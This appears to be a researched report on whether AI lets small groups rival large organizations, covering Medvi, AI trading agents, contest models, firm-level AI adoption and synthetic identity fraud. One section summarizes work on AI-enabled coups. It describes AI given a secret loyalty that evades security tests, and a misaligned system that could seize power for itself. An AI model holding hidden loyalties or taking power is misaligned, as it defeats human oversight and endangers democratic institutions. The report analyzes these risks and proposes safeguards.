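Solo companies also started with more revenue than companies with several founders, but they lost that lead. By the 24th month, the top tenth of multi-founder companies earned 53 percent more than the top tenth of solo ones, even after Carey accounted for investment. Among the very best companies without outside funding, the gap was only 5 percent. These two-year comparisons use companies formed in 2022 and 2023, before agents could do long tasks. They show that a second founder was valuable then, perhaps for selling, hiring or catching mistakes, but the results might differ for companies formed later.

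### Medvi: two employees and many suppliers

Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online in the United States. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles in 2024 with $20,000 and later hired his brother. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that the company had sales of $401 million in 2025. That is about $200 million for each of its two employees.

Gallagher used AI tools to write the company's software and website, make its advertisements, answer customers and analyze its performance. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop, supplied the doctors and pharmacies.

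| Function | Who performed it |
|---|---|
| Software, website text and business analysis | AI tools, directed by Gallagher |
| Advertising images and videos | AI tools |
| Routine customer service | AI tools |
| Prescribing drugs | Licensed doctors, through outside platforms |
| Preparing and dispensing drugs | Licensed pharmacies, through outside platforms |
| Signing contracts and answering to regulators | The owner and the company |

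AI replaced much of the marketing and software departments that a company like Medvi would once have needed, but not the doctors or pharmacists, who worked for other companies. Sales per employee is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI did. A fair count of the people behind Medvi's $401 million in sales would include everyone who reviewed patients' forms, filled vials or packed boxes.

AI-made advertising also got Medvi into trouble. Some advertisements for its products featured doctors who did not exist. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, sent the company a warning letter about false or misleading claims for its compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not approve. A warning letter demands corrections, and ignoring it can lead to seizures or court orders. Medvi has also faced lawsuits.

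The letter came after the company's $401 million year. Medvi needed real doctors from the start because a pharmacy cannot lawfully dispense these drugs without a prescription, but nobody had to verify the doctors in an advertisement before it ran. The prescription requirement shaped how Medvi built its business because pharmacies enforced it before each sale, while the advertising rules affected the company only later.

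In an experiment, the company Listen tried to go further and remove the owner from daily work as well. Its agent ran a "zero-person company", but people had to open the company's advertising and payment accounts. This was a minor chore for Medvi, since Gallagher could open an account in his own name or the company's. An agent can't do so if the platform requires a responsible human. That requirement is a gate, so making the agent more capable would not remove it.

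### Whether renting functions gives a group power

Medvi's sales support the view that renting is a real source of power. Its founder did not have to qualify as a doctor, obtain a pharmacy licence or raise the money to buy a clinic, because he could contract with organizations that had already done so. Large companies also depend on suppliers, and that does not make them powerless. Renting can even let a small group operate lawfully in a field that requires a licence, because the licensed supplier takes responsibility for the regulated work.

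Renting is also becoming easier. Stripe advertises that Atlas can give a founder a company, a bank account and a way to accept payments within two business days. Twenty years ago, a founder would have had to negotiate for each of these separately.

The argument that a company depends on its suppliers rests on what happens when one leaves. Suppose a company rents five essential functions, each from a different supplier, and each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of dropping the company in a given year. The chance of losing at least one function that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With two such suppliers for every function, it falls to about 1 percent.

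Independence is doubtful. Medvi had two medical platforms, which protected it if one went bankrupt or raised its prices. Having two would help less if regulators decided that prescribing through such platforms was too lax, because both would have to follow the same rule. A licensed supplier also has other clients and a licence to protect, so it may drop a controversial customer before any regulator orders it to. An in-house medical department would be much slower to abandon its employer.

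A supplier can also depend on a customer that provides a large part of its income. A company with Medvi's sales can bargain for better terms and attract rival suppliers, while a new company with twenty customers has to accept the standard contract, including the clause that lets the supplier end it. Renting therefore gives the most secure power to small groups that already have large sales.

A group that relies on agents also depends on the developers whose AI it rents. This dependence looks easier to escape than Medvi's dependence on doctors and pharmacies, because the group can switch developers or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Mantell and Stewart report that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models match the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the lag is similar for office work, a group cut off by every leading developer would have to use AI about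 half a year behind the best available. If Medvi lost its doctors and pharmacies, it could not lawfully fill another prescription until it found new ones.

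## Whether AI-run trading can supply the money

Small groups usually get money from investors or lenders, who want a share of the business, collateral or a record of success. If an AI agent could trade well enough on its own, a group could start with its savings and use the profits as its budget instead. The group would need a brokerage account, but no staff or premises. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, however, agents earned less than an investor would have by buying the whole market. A few firms with specialized forecasting systems report very large gains, but in small markets.

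### How a trading agent works

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a typical agent built on a large language model (LLM). After every fifth trading day, a program writes a prompt with recent price changes, trading volumes and headlines for 56 large American companies, along with the agent's cash and holdings. The model judges which stocks look promising and replies with a list of orders, which a broker or simulator fills when the market next opens. The software also enforces some limits. Wang's agents, for example, could hold at most ten stocks and could not bet on a stock's price falling.

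The forecast can fail because the price already reflects the news. The models that traded actively tended to buy stocks with good news, but those stocks did no better than others over the next five days. Wang found no measurable gain left for buyers an hour after a headline appeared.

AI trading agents can also fail to control risk. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied agents that used leverage, taking positions larger than the money behind them. The typical position was five times as large in both calm and wild markets, so a 20 percent fall in price would wipe out the stake. Forced closures of losing positions rose from 0.7 percent in the calmest markets to 4.3 percent in the wildest. Making the models calculate how far the price could fall before a forced closure did not make them more careful. Barton and colleagues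 conclude that the limit has to be in the software that places the orders.

The same agents were bad at keeping gains. About 43 percent of their positions were up by at least 3 percent at some point in the first day, but nearly half of those closed at a loss.

### How agents have performed

Tests on past data can overstate the skill of an AI that remembers what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved in 20-day periods of 2022. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Live tests avoid this problem, but ThinkAdvisor (2026) notes that they tend to be short, perhaps because the agents mostly lose money.

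In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents on live prices with simulated money. The Alpha Arena contest gave six well-known models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists their final balances. The table compares these results with those of Barton and colleagues and of Wang, who replayed the 2026 market. Company names were hidden in the Wang runs shown.

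| Test | Period | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | Just over two weeks, ending November 2025 | Two models gained 22% and 5%; four lost 42% to 59% | None reported |
| Barton and colleagues, 3,505 real-money accounts in novelty cryptocurrencies | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 16% of accounts made money | None reported |
| Barton and colleagues, mostly simulated accounts with leverage | One week in August 2026 | 15% of accounts made money | 53% of human traders' accounts |
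| Wang, six models trading US stocks | January 2 to November 11, 2026 | Model averages from −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 |
| Fayaz and colleagues, US stocks | Seven trading days, October 2026 | +0.62% | +1.86% for the same fund |

Wang's agents missed part of the year's rise because they kept an average of 43 percent of their money in cash, so Wang also calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs, which included replays of 2020 and 2022, had an alpha clearly different from zero. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year. A simple rule that followed price trends earned 19 percent in 2026, more than any of the agents.

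One year is too short to reveal modest skill. In Wang's data, chance alone moves a run's annual alpha by about 7 percentage points either way. An agent that truly beat the market by 5 points a year would need about eight years of trading to prove it. Wang tested only small and mid-size models. Fayaz and colleagues tested stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, but for only seven days.

Some results are better. *When Agents Trade*, a live test from 2025, reports that AI agents often beat buying and holding. But one agent design's return on Tesla shares ranged from a 39 percent loss to a 22 percent gain, depending on which model ran it. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a Tsinghua University test on Chinese stocks with the names hidden, from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The best model gained 85 percent while the index gained 37 percent, and another model lost 24 percent.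 A group would have to choose a model before knowing which would do best.

Large banks are testing agents as well. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight agents beat a standard mix of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds. The best agent beat it by 0.7 percentage points a year, or $700 on a $100,000 account, according to 李's Chinese news report *AI基金经理更厉害？*. JPMorgan warned that this was no evidence of a lasting ability to beat the market.

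### Good forecasts and market prices

AI has done better at predicting events. In September 2026 the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, had its first AI winner (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In another Metaculus comparison, published in December, a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

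A trader has to beat the market price, which already combines many people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench, a test that shows most entrants a market price for some of its questions, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably did better after adjusting for the number of entries. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. The two entries that came closest to demonstrably beating the price were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. An AI can therefore equal the best human forecasters and still have little to gain from trading.

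The best case for AI traders comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The founder of a startup called Preseen told the blog that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it, so these reports are weak evidence of how a typical group would do. But Preseen's AI also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and won a Metaculus contest on financial questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its returns.

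### Why profits do not keep growing

Even an excellent return takes a long time to turn a small stake into a large organization's capital. At an annual return r, the number of years needed is

t = ln(target / stake) / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual return | Years from $100,000 to $10 million | Years from $100,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.3 | 96.6 |
| 20% | 25.3 | 50.5 |
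| 50% | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 13.3 |

These figures assume the group pays no tax and withdraws nothing, but a group that needs a budget now would have to withdraw money. A 20 percent annual return on $100,000 is $20,000, less than one salary. Astral Codex Ten reports paying $8 for a single forecast from FutureSearch's AI. At that price, the year's profit would buy 2,500 forecasts, or about ten per trading day.

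High returns also shrink as the sum grows, because a large order pushes the price against the person placing it. Wang's simulator charges for this with a common approximation:

cost = σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is how much the stock's price typically moves in a day, Q is the size of the order, and V is the value of the stock traded each day. Suppose an agent finds a stock that is 0.3 percent too cheap, with σ of 2 percent and V of $50 million. Counting only the cost of buying, an order for $50,000 makes about $118. An order for $500,000 makes $500, the most this opportunity can yield, and an order above about $1.1 million loses money.

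Preseen's founder ran into a similar limit. He said it was impossible to grow $2 million by the same multiple again, to more than $100 billion, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

### What cheap analysis does to trading profits

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why some trading profits should survive competition. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by doing research, so people would stop. Prices would then become less accurate, and research would pay again. Markets should therefore settle where prices are wrong by just enough to cover the cost of research. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, this happens when

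c = (1 / 2a) × ln(V_price / V_research)

where c is the cost of research and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. V_price is the uncertainty about an asset's value for someone who sees only its price, and V_research is the uncertainty for someone who has also done the research. If AI makes research cheaper, c falls, more people do it, and the two uncertainties move closer together. The price then reveals nearly everything the research could, and the profit from doing the research falls along with its cost.

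Under this argument, an early user of better AI could profit until others catch up. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasters. Six months at an annual return of 100 percent would turn $100,000 into about $141,000. A group could keep an advantage for longer if it had data that others could not buy, but its profits would then come from the data, which better AI would not supply.

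### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Competition may not drive profits down as far as Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several trading programs receive private information about an asset. The programs learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how much each possible order earns. A program that trades heavily moves the price and reveals its information. If all of them trade cautiously, the price stays wrong for longer and they share larger profits.

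The programs learned this caution without agreeing or communicating. In some conditions they punished heavy trading. When prices moved unusually, they traded aggressively for a period and wiped out everyone's profits, so holding back earned more. In other conditions, Fair Observer explains, the programs held back because they shared a bias in how they learned.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs made none. That is a fair complaint about the word, but the programs still made the profits. The lack of an agreement may also make those profits harder to stop, since competition law generally targets agreements.

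If real markets worked this way, the extra profits would come from outsiders without good information, who would get worse prices. A small group with equally good information could do well by trading more heavily than the cautious programs until those programs responded. However, the evidence comes from simulations of simple learning programs and does not show that language models collude on real exchanges.

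Language models sometimes make the same trades without learning to cooperate. In Fayaz and colleagues' test, all 50 agents built on Claude Opus bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not see other agents' messages. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. A group that rents a popular model may therefore place the same orders at the same time as many of the model's other customers.

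### Gates and small markets

Opening a brokerage account normally requires proof of identity, so the AI agent's owner has to open it. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the German firm Scalable Capital already lets customers trade through Claude and ChatGPT. Some cryptocurrency exchanges run as software and don't check users' identities, but a group that wants to pay rent or wages from its profits usually has to convert them to ordinary currency through a company that does check.

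Other rules matter more as the sums grow. Many futures and event markets limit how large a position one trader may hold. Market-abuse laws forbid trading on inside information or placing fake orders to mislead others, and an owner can't escape them by leaving the decisions to an agent. Few of these rules would restrict an honest group trading $100,000 of its own money. Such a group needs far less permission than a clinic or a bank, so its main obstacle is the rivalry limit.

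Small groups may face weaker rivals in markets too small to interest large funds. A $2 million gain would raise the value of a $10 billion fund by 0.02 percent, hardly enough to justify an analyst's time, but it would pay five people $100,000 a year for four years. A skilled human forecaster might study an obscure market for several hours and be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price adjusted. An AI can search hundreds of such markets every week, which could make them worth the effort for the first few groups that try.

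## What happens when large organizations use the same AI

AI could let a three-person tax firm prepare ten times as many returns without winning it any new customers, if a competing national chain uses AI too. The firm would have an absolute advantage but no relative advantage over the chain. The absolute gain is enough for a group that wants to write a free textbook, but not for one that has to outdo rivals to win a contract, an election or a lawsuit.

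### A model of rivalry

Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, which turns two sides' resources into a chance of winning. A common version is

chance of winning = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Here x is the group's effective resources, y is its rival's, and m measures how strongly size affects the outcome. Better AI raises a side's effective resources because it lets the same people and money get more done. At m = 0, size has no effect and each side has an even chance of winning. As m grows, the larger side becomes almost certain to win.

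Suppose the rival starts with a hundred times the group's resources.

| Effect of AI | Group's resources | Rival's resources | Group's chance at m = 1 | Group's chance at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Both gain tenfold | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Group gains tenfold, rival twofold | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| Group gains twofold, rival tenfold | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

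If both sides gain equally, the group's chance stays the same however large the gain. Gaining five times as much as its rival raises the group's chance considerably, but that chance is still small. The group would have to gain a hundred times as much as its rival to have an even chance, whatever the value of m.

The value of m varies between contests and is hard to measure. It is probably low when judges compare single pieces of work, such as logo designs, and high in a price war, where the side with more cash can hold out longer.

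A group can often do better by competing where its rival commits few resources. If the rival commits only 2 of its 100 units to a minor market, the group's chance there is 33 percent at m = 1 and 20 percent at m = 2, even without AI. The rival may commit more once it notices the group.

Incumbents also face many challengers at once. If 100 groups each attack a different market with an independent 4.8 percent chance of success, about five should succeed, compared with one before AI. Large firms could therefore lose more markets to small groups even though each group would still probably fail.

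### Which side gains more

Small groups spend less time coordinating. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, while 500 people form 124,750. Large organizations avoid most of those conversations by using managers and departments, which cause their own delays. A new group also has no twenty-year-old payroll program to work around and no committee that must approve a new tool. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kim and Koning that startups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers.

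Established companies can afford more computing, which is an advantage when one researcher's agents can use $600,000 worth of AI a year. They have private records of past sales, repairs or insurance claims that their AI can learn from. They may also get the strongest models earlier, as Google's selected robotics partners do. And they can offer a new product to customers they already have.

Private data may become more valuable as AI improves. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that AI makes it easy for everyone to extract the useful parts of public information, so public information gives nobody an advantage. They argue that profits then go to organizations that can keep information secret or have the scale and capital to exploit it. They doubt that open models would fix this if the best closed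 models stay ahead, or if making money from an open model takes capital. Their argument is theoretical. Small groups can also have private data, but large organizations usually have much more.

### AI use by size of firm

So far, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026) charts the same survey to August and shows a similar gap. The gap is wider in Ireland, where the Central Statistics Office reports that 57.7 percent of large enterprises and 17.2 percent of small ones used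 AI in 2025.

These figures exaggerate the difference between small and large firms in how keen people are to use AI, because a large firm has more people who might start. If every employee independently had a 1 percent chance of introducing AI, a firm of four would have a 4 percent chance of using it and a firm of 250 would have a 92 percent chance. Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57 percent of them use it in three or fewer business functions.

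The level of adoption is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares two American surveys from late 2025 that put adoption at 18 percent and 78 percent. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher gives more weight to firms with more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the first survey by employment and gets just 32 percent, so weighting explains only part of the gap.

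A firm's age may be a better guide to its use of AI than its size. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that younger and more productive firms used AI more. The average small business is a poor stand-in for a group that sets out to replace a large staff with AI, because many small businesses are cafés or plumbing firms with little reason to try.

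### Whether AI favors firms that are already large

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, so firms can evidently use AI without gaining from it.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI raised output per worker at European firms by 4 percent on average, mostly in medium and large firms. Because productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, the paper estimates the effect by using the adoption rates of similar American firms. Spending on software, data and training increased the benefit, and large firms can usually afford more of all three.

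A gain of 4 percent hardly matters in the contest model. If the large rival gains 4 percent and the group gains nothing, the group's chance at m = 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.95 percent. But these averages mostly reflect AI from before the agents of 2026, so they can't rule out a much larger difference now.

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied which American public companies had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that an organization manages for its staff. The buyers were larger and more valuable than other companies and spent more on research. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that already had it at the start. But the study leaves out ordinary subscriptions, which a three-person group would probably use, and its comparison of companies doesn't show that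 AI made the buyers successful.

The best evidence on the other side comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometers and marked those where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s. They compared these cells with others in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

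After the release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. That is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China. Small firms account for the whole increase, and fewer large firms started. The new firms also had smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a company for the first time. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test with patents unrelated to AI, the effect mostly disappeared, so the general inventiveness of an area doesn't explain the increase.

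Cai and colleagues' data support the claim that AI makes it easier to start a small firm, but not their broader conclusion that AI promotes competition. Registering a company is a gain in absolute terms, but the study does not show that the new firms took business from large ones, or even that they survived. AI could well help small firms start and also help large firms grow.

### Competition among small firms

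A small group also has to compete with other small groups that have the same AI, and Stripe's data on solo founders suggest that this competition is getting harder. Carey reports that median revenue in a company's first six months fell 23 percent in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19 percent. The ratio of top-tenth to median revenue rose from 34 to 61 over four years. If Carey calculated that ratio on the same basis as the 2025 changes, it was about 39 in 2024, so roughly four fifths of the rise came in 2025.

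Crowding could produce this pattern. When building an app takes a weekend, customers face far more apps than they can try. Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, models a market in which AI makes content almost free to produce, and the resulting volume makes good work harder to find. In the model, some producers leave and little work of middling quality remains. Zhang models content in general and does not test the model against Stripe's data.

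The median could also have fallen without any extra competition if AI encouraged many people with half-formed ideas to register companies. But those companies would also have lowered the figure for the top tenth, so its rise suggests that the most successful founders did earn more.

Keeping customers seems to be harder than building something to sell. In the top tenth of solo companies formed in 2022 and 2023, nearly 30 percent of customers came back the following month, compared with 8 percent at companies in the middle. Companies whose products relied on AI models earned more than other solo companies from about the median up to the 95th percentile, but there was almost no difference at the 99th, so building on AI apparently doesn't explain the success of the top earners.

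### When attack and defense both grow

The contest function above assumes that only the ratio of resources matters. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why this can be wrong when one side attacks and the other defends. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go around half a wall, so a complete wall protects the country much more than twice as well. Doubling both sides' spending can therefore change who wins.

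Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed. If each side's discoveries are random, and neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of usable flaws is

S = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and AI multiplies both sides' discoveries by the same amount.

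| AI multiplies both sides by | Attacker finds | Defenders find | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

If both sides improve equally, the attacker benefits until the defenders find half the flaws, and the defenders benefit after that. A small group of hackers could therefore become more dangerous for some years and then less so, even if its size relative to the defenders stays the same.

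The model favors defenders by assuming that nobody adds new flaws and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. In practice, a hospital may run unrepaired software for years. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win decisively only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. But if both sides use similar AI, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Copies of one AI model can behave alike, as Fayaz and colleagues' trading agents did.

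Growth on both sides eventually favors defenders if they can cover every point of attack and if covering a point stops any attack there. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a ship launched enough to form a wall. If each interceptor hits half the time and two are fired at each missile, on average 25 missiles out of 100 get through, and 250 out of 1,000. A bank that screens applications for false identities may have the same problem, since its checks sometimes fail and fraudsters can use AI to keep producing applications.

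Some writers doubt that technology changes the balance between attack and defense much, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) objects that deaths in conflict don't measure this balance. For example, a weapon that makes attack easy may also deter countries from fighting.

### Taking control from inside

The contest function treats each side as united, but a few people inside a large organization might take it over by controlling its AI. These insiders already have access to the organization's money, legal identity and permissions, so they avoid most of the bottlenecks that stop outsiders.

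*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group could use AI to seize a government, even in an established democracy. People who stage a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Leaders could avoid this by replacing staff with AI loyal only to them. The people who build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty that goes undetected in security tests and takes effect after an army has started using it. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

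The contest function can describe such a split if we divide the organization's resources between the insiders and everyone else. Suppose the insiders have 1 unit of their own and the organization has 100. If they control AI that supplies 10 of the 100, their chance of beating the rest is 11 percent at m = 1 and 1.5 percent at m = 2. If the AI supplies 90, their chance is 90 percent at m = 1 and 99 percent at m = 2. A higher m gives size more weight, which makes a large organization safer from outsiders but more vulnerable to whoever controls most of its resources.

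Employees can restrain the leaders of companies as well as states. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. The employees had this influence because OpenAI could not operate without them, and they would have less if AI could do their jobs.

One objection to the coup scenario is that organizations still depend on people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms using AI rely on it only to assist with tasks, and that AI has reduced employment in only 2 percent of firms. No army could replace its soldiers with the robots of 2026. These facts are good evidence that such a coup is not possible yet, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about AI that is more broadly capable than people.

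The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power can't easily enlist others to help control it, so a misaligned system (one with aims its users don't share) could take power for itself. That risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones would put everyone else in greater danger.

Exclusive access to the best AI may not last long either, since rivals and open-weight models tend to catch up within months. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much the insiders could do in those months.

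Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures require people whom the leaders cannot overrule, because a chief executive who can dismiss the auditors can probably also change the AI's instructions.

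## Synthetic identity fraud as a test of identity checks

People who take over an organization from inside also get its bank accounts and legal name. Outsiders need their own, and a bank will not open an account until it accepts that applicants are who they claim to be. This check would be much less effective if AI could invent people convincingly enough to pass it. Criminals have tried to pass such checks with invented identities for years, and lenders have good reason to count their losses, so identity fraud offers some evidence on whether AI is weakening the checks or banks are keeping up.

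### What a bank checks and what AI makes cheaper

FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, an analysis by the US Treasury's financial crimes office, divides an identity check into three steps. The bank first checks that the identity exists, by comparing the name, date of birth and documents with government records or other independent data. It then checks that the identity belongs to the applicant, for example by matching a live video to the photo on a driver's licence. Whenever the customer returns, the bank checks that they are the same person, using, for example, a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Many banks also monitor account activity afterward.

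A synthetic identity combines real and invented data, such as a child's Social Security number and a made-up name. A victim of ordinary identity theft may notice a strange bill and complain, but usually nobody complains about a synthetic identity because the whole identity belongs to no real person. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that a fraudster may repay a credit card on time until the limit rises, then borrow heavily and vanish. The lender may never learn that the customer was invented, and may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

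Generative AI mainly makes it easier to produce what applicants show the bank, including realistic documents, faces, voices and video. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) adds that it can invent supporting records, such as those for a set of parents. Generative AI also lets one person prepare many more applications. At a discussion held by ACAMS, an association of people who fight financial crime, one participant said that identity documents were becoming "essentially useless".

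AI has less effect on records that other organizations hold. The Boston Fed calls synthetic identities shallow because they lack the old phone numbers, years of utility bills and long credit histories that real people have. A fraudster can't create a ten-year-old phone contract this week, but could start thousands of identities now and have AI agents maintain them, so this protection may weaken with time. The British fraud-prevention service Cifas expects criminals to make more use of AI to build credible, long-term profiles (*Fraudscape 2026*, 2026).

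### How to tell whether the gate is holding

Losses from identity fraud depend on three things:

losses = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

If AI is weakening identity checks, a larger share of attempts should succeed, and losses should grow faster than lending. If banks are adapting, attempts should rise while losses per account opened stay about level. Attempts can double without increasing losses if the success rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. Banks can also reduce the loss from each successful fraud by lending less to new customers. If neither the success rate nor the loss per fraud falls, total losses will grow in step with attempts, as in the missile defense example.

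Many of the most alarming statistics count only attempts. Entrust's *Identity Fraud Report*, based on more than a billion identity checks, says that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of people) account for one in five attempts to fool checks of faces and other physical traits. Attempts with deepfaked selfies rose 58 percent in 2025. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports Shufti's projection that deepfake identity fraud will rise 495 percent in 2026. On Shufti's figures, about 94 percent of that increase would come from fake documents, which made up only 12 percent of the total in 2025. Entrust and Shufti both sell identity checks. Even if their figures are right, we should expect many attempts whether or not the checks are stopping them.

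### American losses compared with lending

Mitek, another seller of identity checks, and the research firm Datos Insights estimate that synthetic identities cost American lenders $1.8 billion in 2020 and about $2.94 billion in 2025 on unsecured credit, which means credit cards and other loans without collateral. CFO Dive reports that they expect losses of more than $3.1 billion in 2026.

The first two figures imply growth of 10.3 percent a year, but Mitek also puts the growth of synthetic identity fraud at roughly 16 percent a year. The difference matters for the test because lending was growing too. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Americans' credit card balances, the largest part of unsecured lending, rose from $0.82 trillion at the end of 2020 to $1.28 trillion at the end of 2025, which is growth of 9.3 percent a year.

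| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per $100 of card balances, using Mitek's two figures | 22 cents | 23 cents |
| The same, if losses had grown 16% a year | 22 cents | 30 cents |

The first line shows fraud barely outgrowing lending over five years in which generative AI arrived. The second shows fraud outgrowing lending by a third, as we would expect if identity checks were becoming less effective. Unsecured personal loans grew faster than card balances, so including them would slightly lower both figures for 2025.

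The 2025 figure may be an extension of an older forecast rather than a measurement. Aite Group surveyed 46 fraud executives for *Synthetic Identity Fraud*, a 2020 report that Datos now carries on its site. The report gave the same $1.8 billion for 2020 and forecast $2.42 billion for 2023, which is growth of 10.4 percent a year. Two more years at that rate would bring losses to $2.95 billion in 2025, almost exactly the figure that Mitek and Datos published. They may have measured the losses and found that they had grown at the forecast rate, but if they only extended the forecast, the figure contains no information about the effect of AI.

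Both growth rates also start from an unusually low year. TransUnion, a credit bureau that sponsored the Aite report, found that synthetic fraud fell during the pandemic, and card balances fell in 2020.

### Why estimates range from millions to billions

FinCEN counted about 3,000 reports of suspicious activity with synthetic identities in 2021, involving $182 million, compared with 222,000 reports of ordinary identity theft, involving $36 billion. GAO thinks the synthetic total is probably too low, because banks can report only the cases they recognize.

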